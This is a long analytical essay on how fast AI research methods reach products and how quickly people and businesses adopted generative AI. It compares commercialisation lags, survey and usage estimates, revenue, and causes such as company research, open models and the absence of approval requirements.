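The paper reports that the papers in its sample take about eight years to reach patents and one year to reach repositories. The eight-year figure is not a reliable estimate of the typical delay. The summary gives "up to 8 years", while the results give more than eight. No paper in the sample was more than about eight years old when the data ended, and patents had cited only 3–8% of the papers on each topic. The figure most likely means that the point at which patents have cited half the papers lies beyond the end of the data.

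The one-year figure is more reliable, but it measures an easy step. Septiandri and colleagues count a paper as having reached a repository when its code gets a first star or fork, meaning that one user has bookmarked or copied it. The code is often the authors' own. More than half of the papers on privacy, explainability and sustainability reached a repository, but fewer than half of those on fairness and accountability did. For these two topics the lag could exceed five years, as expected if the lag is the time until half of the papers reach a repository.

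The 200,000-paper study's five-year figure for computer vision and language processing is probably due largely to the age of the papers. GitHub launched in 2008, so research published in 1995 could not appear in code there for at least 13 years. The difference between five years for those fields and one year for responsible-AI research is therefore no evidence that responsible-AI research moves into code faster.

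Responsible-AI papers reached patents or code repositories more often than computer vision and language processing papers, according to figures from Septiandri and colleagues. Added together, their five responsible-AI topics had 1,747 papers, of which 97 (5.6%) reached a patent and 860 (49%) reached a repository. Only 17% of computer vision papers and 19% of language processing papers reached either. Septiandri and colleagues nevertheless conclude that responsible-AI papers reach patents and repositories less often than other AI papers.

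That comparison isn't fair either, because the computer vision and language papers go back to 1980. The researchers had also added 57,754 papers to their collection, chosen because their code was public, which probably raised the share with code among the responsible-AI papers. Patent citations allow a rougher check. Patents cited 5.6% of the responsible-AI papers, slightly more than the 4% of AI papers in the 200,000-paper study, although the responsible-AI papers had less time to attract citations. Nothing here suggests that companies ignore responsible-AI research more than other AI research, though a patent can cite a fairness paper without making any product fairer.

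### Eight methods, one rule

Patents and repositories do not show when the public could first use a method. The table measures the commercialisation lag of eight prominent AI methods in the same way, counting from the first public paper to describe each one.

| Method | First paper | Origin | First product | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large deep networks for image recognition | December 2012 | University (Toronto) | Google+ photo search, May 2013 | 5 months |
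| Neural translation with encoder–decoder networks | June 2014 | University (Montreal and others) | Baidu's translation service, 2015 | About 1 year |
| Diffusion image models | March 2015 | University (Stanford and Berkeley) | DALL-E 2, July 2022 | 7 years 4 months |
| Transformer | June 2017 | Company (Google) | Google Search, October 2019 | 2 years 4 months |
| Training language models and other systems from human feedback | June 2017 | Company (OpenAI and DeepMind) | OpenAI's InstructGPT models, January 2022 | 4 years 7 months |
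| Step-by-step reasoning | January 2022 | Company (Google) | OpenAI's o1, September 2024 | 2 years 8 months |
| Gated attention | May 2025 | Company (Alibaba, with university co-authors) | Qwen3-Next, September 2025 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek Sparse Attention | September 2025 | Company (DeepSeek) | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, September 2025 | Same day |

The two newest methods refine the transformer. Gated attention adds a learned filter to the step where a model relates the words of a text to one another. Sparse attention saves computing time by limiting that step to a selection of the earlier words.

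The median lag is about 20 months and the mean is about 2.3 years. Only diffusion models took longer than Mansfield's average of seven years.

Several entries depend on judgement, even with a fixed rule. One example is diffusion models, which learn to make an image by removing noise step by step. The 2015 paper introduced the idea, but its results weren't competitive with rival methods until a Berkeley paper of June 2020. Counting from the 2020 paper cuts the lag to about two years.

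The count for image recognition could also start in 1989, when Bell Laboratories applied a much smaller version of the Toronto network's design to handwritten digits. Banks were using that version to read cheques by 1996, and that seven-year lag is the same as Mansfield's average. Photo search arrived 24 years after the 1989 paper.

The choice of product matters as much. Google did not switch its own translation service to neural networks until September 2016, so using Google alone would give a lag of more than two years for translation instead of one year. The lag given for the transformer may be slightly too long, since TabNine, a code-completion tool, was offering a transformer-based version for testing by July 2019.

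The date of the first product trained with human feedback depends on how much of the method the product has to use. In the 2017 paper, a second model learned to predict people's preferences, and its predictions then served as rewards. OpenAI announced in January 2022 that models trained with human feedback had become the default in its service for developers, but its later documentation indicates that those versions learned from human ratings without the reward step. If that step is essential, the first product was ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, 5 years 5 months after the paper.

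The lag is hardest to measure for step-by-step reasoning. The January 2022 paper showed that a language model solves more problems if the prompt leads it to write out its working. Anyone with access to a suitable model could try this the same day, so the lag was arguably zero. The table uses o1 because OpenAI trained that model to reason at length before answering. But OpenAI published no full account of that training, so there is no paper from which to measure how long the training method took to reach a product.

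DeepSeek released its model and its paper together, so here too the paper is a poor guide to when the work began. The company's engineers must have had the method for some time before they announced it, and only they could study its risks during that time. When a method appears in a paper years before it appears in a product, as diffusion models did, outside researchers can study its risks in the meantime.

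### Slow patents and fast products

The table and the patent studies can both be right. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers. Ten reach a product after two years, 90 after 12 years, and 900 never do. The successful papers have an average lag of 11 years, but the ten fastest average two. A list of AI's best-known methods is likely to draw from the fast group, because a method usually becomes well known by succeeding.

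The eight methods are a tiny and very unrepresentative sample of the literature. Someone making the same table in 2019 would have left out diffusion models, which then looked like an academic curiosity, and the average lag would have been shorter. The two methods from 2025 also lower the average. By December 2026, a method from May 2025 can have a lag of at most 19 months, so any slower method from that year is missing. Without those two entries, the median rises from 20 months to 30 and the mean from 2.3 years to about three.

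Software companies also have less reason than drug companies to wait for a patent, or to seek one at all. A patent takes two years or more to be granted, and the company may have replaced the product several times by then. It can instead keep its method secret, or publish the code so that others will build on it. Septiandri and colleagues point out that IBM, long the leader in US patents, stopped pursuing that position in 2020, and that many companies value open code even when it reveals part of their technology. It is hard to measure how often AI companies ship products without patenting them, because unpatented products don't appear in patent records.

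Selection explains only part of AI's shorter lags. The famous earlier technologies in the previous section, from the laser to genetically modified seeds, were just as hand-picked, yet their median lag was about four and a half years, nearly twice the 30 months for the six older AI methods. The starting point used for the AI lags doesn't favour AI either. The table counts from the first paper on the method, whereas Mansfield counted from the last academic finding that a product needed, so some of the AI lags would be even shorter under his rule.

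Another weakness of the comparison is that it sets new kinds of products against improvements to existing ones. Somebody has to learn to manufacture a transistor or a new medicine, whereas most of the eight AI methods improved software that people were already using, such as a search engine or a translation service. A better alloy in an existing engine might be a fairer match for gated attention, but no one keeps a list of famous improvements of that kind.

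### University research

The case that AI research reaches products unusually fast is weakest for academic research. *Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower* compared patents that cite their inventors' own papers with patents that cite other people's. In 2018, the inventors' own papers were less than 6.3 years old when cited, while other people's were more than 14.6 years old. Most inventors who cited themselves worked for companies, and Microsoft accounted for about a third of these self-citations. Patents also cited a larger share of the papers from Microsoft (36%), IBM (31%) and Xerox (65%) than of those from MIT (27%), Carnegie Mellon (25%) or the University of California (15%), though the gap was narrower without self-citations.

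These figures cover human-computer interaction before 2019, but the pattern probably holds for AI too, since a company's researchers can take their ideas directly to its product team. Academic ideas usually have to be taken up by another organization. According to Kellogg Insight, nearly 80% of the papers that patents cite directly come from universities and nonprofit institutions, while companies own most of the patents.

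The three university methods in the table took five months, about a year and more than seven years. In the fastest case, Google bought the Toronto researchers' small company in March 2013, two months before photo search launched, and so acquired the people along with the method. Companies can't take this shortcut when the researchers stay at their university.

Critics who say that AI research is rushed to market therefore have a stronger case about the leading companies' own research than about academic research. A few celebrated university findings reached the public within a year. But most academic AI papers have never been cited in a patent, and for those that have, the lag was about as long as in other sciences. The evidence on company research comes from a handful of well-known successes, not a representative sample.

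## How fast people and businesses took up AI

Generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, attracted many users almost at once, whereas many earlier products had few users for years after their first sale. ChatGPT gained its first million users within five days of its launch, according to *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025), and had 400 million by February 2025. These totals don't show what share of a population uses AI or how much they use it. Surveys and usage records can measure both, but two prominent estimates for the United States differ by a factor of nearly two.

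### From 45% to 62% in under two years

Bick, Blandin and Deming added questions about generative AI to an online survey of Americans aged 18–64 (*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, 2024). Respondents first read a definition of generative AI, with ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples. Those with jobs then answered "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" and a question about use outside work. Those without jobs answered one question about any use. Anyone who answered yes counted as a user, however rarely they used it. In late 2024, a quarter of the sample had never heard of generative AI and counted as non-users.

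Each main wave draws about 5,000 responses from a commercial panel, which isn't a random sample, so the economists weight the answers to match official data on age, education, work and other characteristics. Their results are fairly close to those of other surveys. A separate online survey estimated use in late 2024 at 40.7%, compared with their original estimate of 39.6%. A Pew survey that recruited people by postal address, including some without internet access, found that 27% of adults under 65 had used ChatGPT by February 2024. Bick and colleagues found 29% about six to nine months later.

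The share of people using generative AI rose from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 to 51.9% in the second quarter of 2025 and 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the FRED series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The increase averaged about 2.5 percentage points a quarter and showed no sign of slowing. Chance can move one quarter's figure by a point or more, so the long trend is more reliable than any single rise.

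The level of generative AI use is less certain than the trend. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* put use in late 2024 at about 40% in the original working paper and at 45% in the 2026 journal version, a revision as large as two quarters of growth.

### PCs, the internet and the choice of start date

Bick, Blandin and Deming modelled their questions on those that a US government survey had asked about computers since 1984. They measured each technology's adoption from its first mass-market product, and chose the dates partly by asking ChatGPT. The starting points were the IBM PC in 1981, the internet's opening to commercial traffic in 1995, and the launch of ChatGPT in 2022. PCs reached 20% of adults after three years and the internet after two, so even the original figure of 40% meant that generative AI spread about twice as fast.

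Other start dates are defensible. Three popular home computers, including the Apple II, went on sale in 1977. The web became publicly available in 1991, and OpenAI gave selected developers access to its GPT-3 language model in June 2020. The table shows how much the choice of start date matters.

| Technology | Clock starts | Share of people using it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | IBM PC, 1981 | 20% | 3 years |
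| Personal computer | Apple II and two rivals, 1977 | 20% | 7 years |
| Internet | Commercial traffic, 1995 | 60% | 7 years |
| Internet | Public release of the web, 1991 | 60% | 11 years |
| Generative AI | ChatGPT, 2022 | 62% | 3.5 years |
| Generative AI | GPT-3 for selected developers, 2020 | 62% | 6 years |

Generative AI spread slightly faster than the internet even when its start is dated to 2020 and the internet's to 1995, the pair of dates least favourable to AI. That lead is too small to mean much, particularly because the early internet figures cover people of all ages and the AI figures cover only those aged 18–64. PCs spread far more slowly on any of these dates, and had reached only 70% of adults 22 years after the IBM PC came out. Generative AI would look slower than the internet only if its start were dated to a research result, such as the 2017 transformer paper, and the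 internet's to a commercial opening.

Generative AI's lead over PCs came mostly from use outside work. In the working paper, 27% of workers used generative AI for their jobs after two years, close to the 25% who used computers at work three years after the IBM PC. Outside work, the figures were 34% for generative AI and 5% for computers. The journal version has higher estimates and concludes that generative AI spread faster at work too.

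Many AI products are free, whereas PCs were expensive. In an interview for Harvard Gazette's *Generative AI embraced faster than internet, PCs*, Deming suggests that generative AI also spread quickly because people already had computers and internet access. Its fast adoption therefore depended partly on two technologies that took decades to spread.

Gross and colleagues timed 13 technologies from first prototype to 20% of peak use, and the fastest, the LCD television, took 20 years. In the survey, 45% of working-age Americans were using generative AI in late 2024, about seven and a half years after the transformer paper. Because peak use can't exceed 100% of that group, generative AI had already passed 20% of any possible peak. This comparison is based on the number of users, and would look very different if it were based on hours of use.

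### Why one report gives both 53% and 28%

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, gives two figures for generative AI adoption in the United States. It states that adoption reached 53% within three years, but it also ranks the country 24th in the world, at 28.3%. The first figure could easily be mistaken for a world average.

The 53% is the average of four quarterly figures for 2025 from Bick, Blandin and Deming's survey, rounded from 52.6%. The 28.3% is Microsoft's figure for the second half of 2025, when the survey's average was about 55%.

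Microsoft's researchers estimate use from the records of Windows computers whose owners share diagnostic data. Misra and colleagues set out the basic formula:

AI user share = (share of Microsoft users who use AI) × (share of people with a desktop device) × (a factor for mobile use)

Misra and colleagues count visits to a list of AI sites, then scale the result up to cover people on other computers and on phones. They then subtract people counted twice, assuming that using AI on a computer and using it on a phone are independent. If 15% of a country's people used AI on a computer and 15% on a phone, 15% of 15%, or 2.25%, would have done both, so the total would be 30% minus 2.25%, or 27.75%.

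Phone use is probably the largest source of uncertainty in Microsoft's figure, because the researchers don't observe it directly. They assume that people split their AI use between phones and computers the same way they split their internet use in general. If Americans do a larger share of their chatbot use on phones, the figure is too low. It also leaves out AI features inside other software, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026). The survey can count people who use those features, and it includes people who use AI too rarely to show up in a given period. In late 2024, about 7% of respondents said they used AI but had not used it in the previous week.

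A Pew Research Center survey supports the higher estimate. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that about half of 5,119 US adults used chatbots in February 2026. That figure includes people aged 65 and over, who make up a little under a quarter of US adults. About three-quarters of them never use chatbots. Leaving them out raises the share to roughly 57%, almost the same as Bick, Blandin and Deming's 57.9% for the first quarter of 2026. Pew's new figure isn't directly comparable with its older ones, because before 2026 it asked whether people had ever used a chatbot.

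Microsoft's series is more useful for comparing countries and tracking change. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) puts AI use at 31.3% in the United States, which ranks 21st, and 17.8% worldwide. By the second quarter, those figures had risen to 33.0% and 18.8%, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *微软报告* (2026). The worldwide figure amounts to about a billion people.

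Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* partly attributes the low American rank to rural counties, where use averages 16.2%. But even at the metropolitan county average of 32.9%, the country would have ranked only 19th in the first quarter.

### Wide but shallow

Survey figures can overstate how deeply AI is established in businesses. The *AI Index* cites a McKinsey survey in which 88% of respondents in 2025 said their organisation used AI in at least one business function, up from 78% in 2024. An organisation counts even if only one team uses AI. A US Census Bureau survey that Bick, Blandin and Deming cite put adoption among firms at just 5.4% in February 2024.

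The same McKinsey data show much less use of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. In nearly every business function, fewer than 10% of respondents said their organisations had begun to use agents at scale. Even in IT and knowledge management, where agents were most common, about two-thirds reported no use of them. Use was higher among technology companies, 24% of which used agents at scale in software engineering.

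Those figures date from 2025, and agents have since spread quickly in programming. Microsoft counted 83,000 pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) associated with AI agents on GitHub in May 2025 and 2.3 million in March 2026. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Sees Enterprise AI Adoption Accelerate as Copilot Usage Grows* (October 2026) reported that daily users of Microsoft's Copilot assistant had grown more than fivefold and that businesses were using agents in core operations. Microsoft sells Copilot, and neither increase shows what share of businesses now rely on agents.

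The best recent evidence on how deeply workers use AI comes from *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026). In four survey waves between August 2025 and May 2026, the economists showed workers the ten most important tasks for their occupation, then asked which ones they did and which they used generative AI for. In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used it. Use exceeded 70% in only one occupation in six, and did not exceed 70% for any task. It was lowest in personal services and in tasks that involve manual work or direct contact with people or equipment. The economists think liability may discourage use in the parts of this work that concern care or safety.

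They also expect people to use generative AI for more of their tasks over time. More experienced users already do, which suggests that learning to use it for one purpose makes it easier to use for another.

Nearly 90% of people who use generative AI use it every week, and about a quarter use it every day, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, updated in November 2026. Since 62% of working-age adults use generative AI, about 15% of all working-age adults use it daily. Pew's figure for daily use is higher, at about a quarter of all adults, perhaps because people who use a chatbot on most days call that daily.

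Surveys also disagree about whether use at work is still growing. The lab cites one that found a decline and two that found continued growth towards 50%. Executives expected little change in the number of firms using AI over the next three years, with only 4% of firms, on balance, expecting to go from using none to using some.

Users differ greatly in how much they value these tools. The *AI Index* describes an experiment in early 2026 that asked 2,000 people how much money they would accept to give up all generative AI for a month. The average among users was $125 but the median was $11.40, so a minority of users evidently accounts for most of the value.

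### Revenue

Sales are another sign of serious use, because people pay for what they expect to need. Stanford HAI reports that by early 2026 OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached $25 billion and Anthropic's $19 billion. Annualised revenue scales a recent period's sales up to a full year, so for a growing company it is higher than what the company has earned in any year.

OpenAI reached annualised revenue of $1 billion in 2023 and grew to $25 billion in under three years. Google took about seven years, from 2003 to 2010. OpenAI also grew faster after passing $1 billion than Uber, the gas exporter Cheniere Energy and the vaccine maker Moderna did. These comparisons are between exceptional successes, and other AI companies were much smaller. Mistral AI and xAI each had annualised revenue of at most a little over $400 million.

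### The case that diffusion is slow

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will take decades to transform the economy. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, which requires people and organisations to change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because their owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise production.

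Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where errors do the most harm. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when researchers checked it in hospitals. After failures like that, hospitals and regulators have good reason to move slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor also dispute the comparison between AI and PC adoption, because it doesn't account for how little time most people spend using AI or how much a PC cost.

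In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks estimates that software typically takes 20 years or more to reach mass adoption, and that technologies that reshape the economy need more than 50 years of large-scale use to do so. In 1987, Brooks attended a talk about a self-driving car on a German motorway, and such cars are still a small fraction of the traffic in San Francisco.

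Some survey evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. The journal version of Bick, Blandin and Deming's paper estimates that generative AI assisted between 1% and 7% of US work hours, although 45% of working-age adults used it. The low use in care and safety work also fits the argument, though many of those jobs are manual and a chatbot would be of little use in them.

Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment*, however, looks at regular use and still finds very fast growth. It estimates that weekly ChatGPT use reached 10% of the US population just under two years after launch and 30% about six months later. Brooks's 20 years is hard to reconcile with this growth, unless mass adoption means businesses have rebuilt their work around the software.

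Organisations also control less of the process than the slow-diffusion argument suggests. Deming notes that many employees began using AI before their companies formally adopted it. People at home don't need an institution's approval, so patients can ask a chatbot about their symptoms while their hospital may spend years vetting a diagnostic tool. In Pew's survey, one adult in ten used chatbots for emotional support, and a larger share, at most a quarter, used them for medical advice.

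Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about hospitals, power stations and other places where someone is accountable for errors. Their argument is much less reassuring about private use, where mistakes can also do harm but nobody has to approve the tool first.

### More people exposed before anyone knows the faults

Many earlier products spread slowly, which gave people some unplanned protection from their risks. Generative AI spread too fast to give much of that protection, and the next model may give none, because a company can switch its existing users to it within days. ChatGPT already had more than 300 million weekly users in December 2024.

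Companies also find faults sooner when a product has more users, which offsets some of the danger. Suppose a fault harms one user in 100,000 each month, the company notices it after 20 cases, and a repair takes another month. With a million users, the company notices after two months, and the fault harms ten more people during the repair, for a total of 30. With 100 million users, the company notices within a day, but the fault harms another 1,000 people during the repair, for a total of 1,020. Rapid uptake therefore makes fast repair much more important.

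Early discovery doesn't help with harms that build up slowly. If dependence on a chatbot, or the loss of a skill, takes a year to become visible, having more users won't reveal it sooner, and everyone who starts using the product during that year does so before the first clear case appears. Testing before release would also have to run for a year to observe the harm directly, so a few extra weeks would help only if testers could find an early sign of it.

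## Why AI research moves quickly into products

The six pre-2025 AI methods in the earlier table took a median of 30 months to reach a product, while the innovations in Mansfield's first survey took seven years on average. The usual explanations are that AI companies do the research themselves, share much of it openly, need no factory or permit, and have a lot of money. These causes act at different stages. For example, an app store can put a finished chatbot in front of millions of people within days, but it does not shorten the years between a paper and a working chatbot.

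### Research by the companies that sell the products

Before a firm can use a university's finding, someone at the firm has to notice it, reproduce it and persuade managers to pay for development. A company that does its own research can skip some of these steps. In AI, the research result is sometimes the product itself, since a laboratory that trains a record-breaking model can sell access to it.

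Companies now do most research of this kind. Academic laboratories working alone built about 65% of large machine-learning models in the early 2010s but less than 10% in the 2020s, according to 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026). Stanford HAI reports that companies alone built 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, or 91.6%, and universities alone built one. Epoch AI compiles that list by hand and favours models that set records or attract many citations. Setting records now takes more computing power than most universities can afford, so the list is a better guide to who builds the leading models than to who has the ideas.

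Universities still produce most AI publications, with 68% of the 2024 total compared with 11.5% for companies. At the leading conferences, the companies' share depends on whether it is measured by funding or co-authorship. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) searched about 49,800 papers from ten conferences for acknowledgements of company funding. The share of papers with such acknowledgements rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. These figures are minimums because authors sometimes leave out the acknowledgements. The share of papers with at least one company co-author was 38% in 2020, up from 22% in 2000.

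Company-funded papers cite work that is 4.8 years old on average, compared with 5.0 years for papers with no declared funding. This small gap suggests that companies don't learn of new ideas much sooner than anyone else. If their own research reaches products faster, they probably save the time later, when researchers hand a method to the product team.

Even that step can take a long time inside one company. In *Building Breakthrough Products Using AI Research*, Ghotbi and White describe a feature of Cortana, Microsoft's former digital assistant, that found promises in a user's outgoing emails and reminded the user to keep them. Microsoft's researchers had shown that this was feasible more than ten years before the Cortana team began work on it, but having the research did not help much until somebody wanted the product. The old model was still too inaccurate and too slow to use. The team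 tried new versions on more than 2,000 people in an internal test and learned, for example, that users don't regard "I will be 10 minutes late to the meeting" as a promise they need to track. It then released the feature to volunteers outside the company, and finally to everyone.

### Researchers who change jobs

Much of the knowledge needed to build a model, such as which settings failed and how to rescue a training run that goes wrong, never appears in a paper. Researchers take it with them when they change jobs. Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the transformer paper, left Google in 2021 to found the chatbot company Character.AI and returned in 2024. In June 2026 he left again, this time for OpenAI, as Southern (2026) reported in *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*.

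Large companies also pay to get such people back or keep ties with them. In July 2025 Google hired key staff from Windsurf, a start-up that made coding tools, and paid $2.4 billion to license some of its technology, according to Stanford HAI. When Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left in August 2026 to found a start-up with three colleagues, Google became one of its first investors and agreed to supply computing power, according to 凤凰网's *只失业了一秒钟！离开谷歌后，“AI教父”创业了* (2026).

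AI researchers move mostly from universities to companies. The share of new AI doctoral graduates going into industry rose from 40.9% in 2011 to 70.7% in 2022, according to figures cited in *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026). Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, found a similar shift towards the top technology firms among 150,000 computer scientists between 2005 and 2020. Pay and computing power are obvious reasons. The best-paid 1% of AI researchers earn about $1.94 million a year in companies and $392,000 in universities, according to 爱范儿. Joey Gonzalez, a professor at Berkeley, expects most colleagues who have joined AI companies on academic leave to stay at those companies, according to 张, in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*.

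These studies count researchers' moves to industry but don't measure how long products take to appear, so the evidence that moves shorten the lag comes from individual cases. The clearest is the Toronto group, whose method reached Google's photo search two months after Google bought their company. But *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* found that researchers' work tends to become less novel and less influential after they join industry. Part of that drop may occur because companies keep their best results to themselves, but if the rest is real, hiring researchers speeds up the use of existing ideas while reducing the supply of new ones.

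### Open papers, code and models

A company can quickly use a finding it did not make if the paper, the code and the trained model are free to download. AI researchers usually post their papers online as preprints, without waiting for peer review. *The Pace of Artificial Intelligence Innovations* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2020) counted 3.8 new AI preprints an hour in 2019. Preprints from 2014–19 received their first citation after about 0.2 years on average, roughly five times as fast as those from 2000–07.

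Right-censoring exaggerates that acceleration. The preprints were collected in February 2020, so a paper from late 2019 could enter the average only if it was cited within weeks. The field had also grown enormously, and a paper with more potential readers will get its first citation sooner.

Code is just as plentiful. GitHub held about 5.6 million AI projects in 2025, according to Stanford HAI, though fewer than 4% had ten or more stars, which users give to bookmark a project. Uploads of models to Hugging Face, a site for sharing them, more than tripled between 2023 and 2025. Many of these models come with their weights, the numbers set during training, so a company can adapt them without paying to train its own.

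The leading developers are much less open about how they build their models. They withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025. The most common form of release, used for 45 of the 95, was an API, a paid connection that lets other companies' software use a model running on the developer's computers. A start-up can use an API to build a product on a method it cannot inspect. Openness helps to explain how quickly competitors catch up, but a company can sell a method it invented without any outside publication.

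Some researchers want research to reach products even faster. *Academia x Industry* (2026), a paper on chip design, proposes that researchers package their findings as tools that AI agents can import directly, so engineers no longer have to reproduce each result by hand.

### One model, many products

The Cortana team had to collect data and refine a model just to find promises in emails. A developer today can ask a general model to do this and have a rough version working the same afternoon. The slow and expensive research goes into the general model, and each new product needs only instructions, a user interface and some testing.

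AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, illustrates the change. It came from a team that spent years on that one problem. 爱范儿, citing a *Financial Times* report, writes that Google has since reassigned most of the original authors, some of them to work on research agents built on Gemini, its general model. Google's Pushmeet Kohli replied that the science team had broadened its work but had not changed direction.

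This cause probably matters more for recent products than for the methods in the earlier table, several of which reached the public in specialised systems. It also means that a weakness in a general model can spread to hundreds of products at once, including some whose makers have never tested for it. A repair to the model can reach those products just as quickly.

### No new factory and usually no permit

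A company can release a chatbot through a website or an app on devices people already own, without the new manufacturing that the transistor required. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its R1 reasoning model on 20 January 2025. A week later, its chatbot was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store.

AI depends on chip factories, but a new AI product rarely needs its own. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost every leading AI chip, and the same chips run search engines, coding tools and chatbots. According to Stanford HAI, the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so developers have usually found capacity for new products, though not always as much as they wanted.

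Most AI products do not need a regulator's approval. Drug companies in the United States must test their products before selling them, but developers of general chatbots have no comparable duty. Approval rules usually depend on the purpose that the seller declares. Software sold to diagnose a disease counts as a medical device, but a chatbot generally does not, even if it discusses the disease.

### Money

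Companies and investors put $581.7 billion into AI in 2025, more than twice the 2024 total, according to Stanford HAI. Private investment, which funds growing companies most directly, was $344.7 billion. About $214 billion went on mergers and acquisitions, which mostly transfer existing companies between owners. Separately, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent $380 billion on AI in 2025, including on their own data centres, and expected to spend $650 billion in 2026, according to Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* (2026).

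Money can shorten the time from research to product by letting a company try several approaches at once, or build the computers for a product before the product has customers. Investors also expect a return, which gives developers a reason to release early and may influence their decisions about safety.

The timing of investment, however, suggests that research can reach products quickly without large sums. Total AI investment was only $14.6 billion in 2013, when the Toronto group's method reached photo search. It fell by 44% between 2021 and 2023, from $360.7 billion to $201 billion, while ChatGPT was becoming one of the fastest-spreading products ever. Investment surged in 2025, after that success. Money probably has more effect on how large models become and how many people can use them than on how soon a method reaches its first product.

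### Code written by AI

AI developers increasingly use their own models to build the next ones. In September 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code, according to a securities filing described in 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). In the third quarter, the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. That estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervise the work.

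Producing 45 times as much code does not necessarily bring products out 45 times sooner. Some of the extra code may be longer than it needs to be, or serve experiments that the company later drops. Products also take work besides writing code. Suppose a product takes ten months, of which programmers spend four writing code. If AI makes the writing 45 times faster, those four months shrink to less than three days, but the product still takes about six months. If two of those six months are safety testing, testing has gone from a fifth of the schedule to a third, even though it takes as long as before. Managers who want to save more time will naturally consider shortening the testing, although AI can speed up parts of it too.

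AI-written code may shorten future lags between research and product. Anthropic considers a drastic acceleration "imminent", according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). But AI-written code cannot explain the short lags of the 2010s, when models could not yet write much useful code.

### Chatbots, breast screening and driverless cars

All these causes operated during the same years, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Comparing AI products helps, because some that draw on closely related science have faced very different obstacles. For example, the family of networks behind photo search was later trained to read breast X-rays and to recognise pedestrians.

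| Product | Research | First public product | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo search | Toronto paper, December 2012 | Google+ photo search, May 2013 | 5 months |
| Chatbots | Transformer paper, June 2017 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 5 years 5 months |
| Breast-screening software | Toronto paper, December 2012 | US clearance of Transpara, November 2018 | 5 years 11 months |
| Driverless cars | Toronto paper, December 2012 | Waymo's driverless rides open to the public in Phoenix, October 2020 | 7 years 10 months |

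The dates for the last two products are less certain than they look. Clearance allows a product to be sold but doesn't show when sales began, and they may have begun earlier outside the United States. Google started the project that became Waymo in January 2009, before it could use the Toronto method, so counting from then gives a lag of nearly 12 years. Waymo had also been selling rides since December 2018, but with a person at the wheel who could take over.

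Photo search and breast screening are the closest comparison, because both use software to analyse images and both could run on existing equipment. Photo search took five months to become a product, while breast screening took almost six years. Regulators and doctors want evidence before screening software is used because a missed tumour can be fatal, whereas a mislabelled photo is only an annoyance. The formal review explains little of the delay, since the US Food and Drug Administration typically clears such software within months of an application. Developers spent far longer collecting scans with known outcomes, training the software and showing that it worked.

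Chatbots took almost as long as breast-screening software to reach the public, even though no regulator was holding them back. Developers first had to build much larger models and teach them to follow instructions. Approval rules therefore don't easily explain the difference between the two products, which diverged after launch. The public took up ChatGPT almost at once, without a trial of whether it benefited users. Transpara, the breast-screening software, went into a Swedish trial that began recruiting women in 2021 and reported its full results in January 2026, more than seven years after the software's American clearance.

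In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers and colleagues (2026) report a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either the usual mammogram reading by two radiologists or a reading supported by AI. In the AI group, the software scored each scan for risk, and usually only the riskiest scans went to a second radiologist. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though chance could explain that difference.

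More money or faster computers could hardly have shortened this trial, because the researchers had to wait up to two years after each scan to learn which cancers the screening had missed. Doctors had good reason to want the answer, because the US regulator had approved an earlier generation of screening software in 1998, and that software was already in wide use when large studies found that it did not make screening more accurate.

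Driverless cars show that in-house research and money are not enough to bring a product to market quickly. Waymo had both, as part of Google and then of its parent company, Alphabet, but took almost 12 years to launch. Approval was not the main obstacle, at least at first, because Waymo launched in Phoenix, Arizona, where the state required little more than a written statement that its cars complied with the law. California allowed Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco in August 2023, almost three years later. Waiting for permission therefore accounts for at most three years of delay, and probably less, since San Francisco's streets are also harder to drive on.

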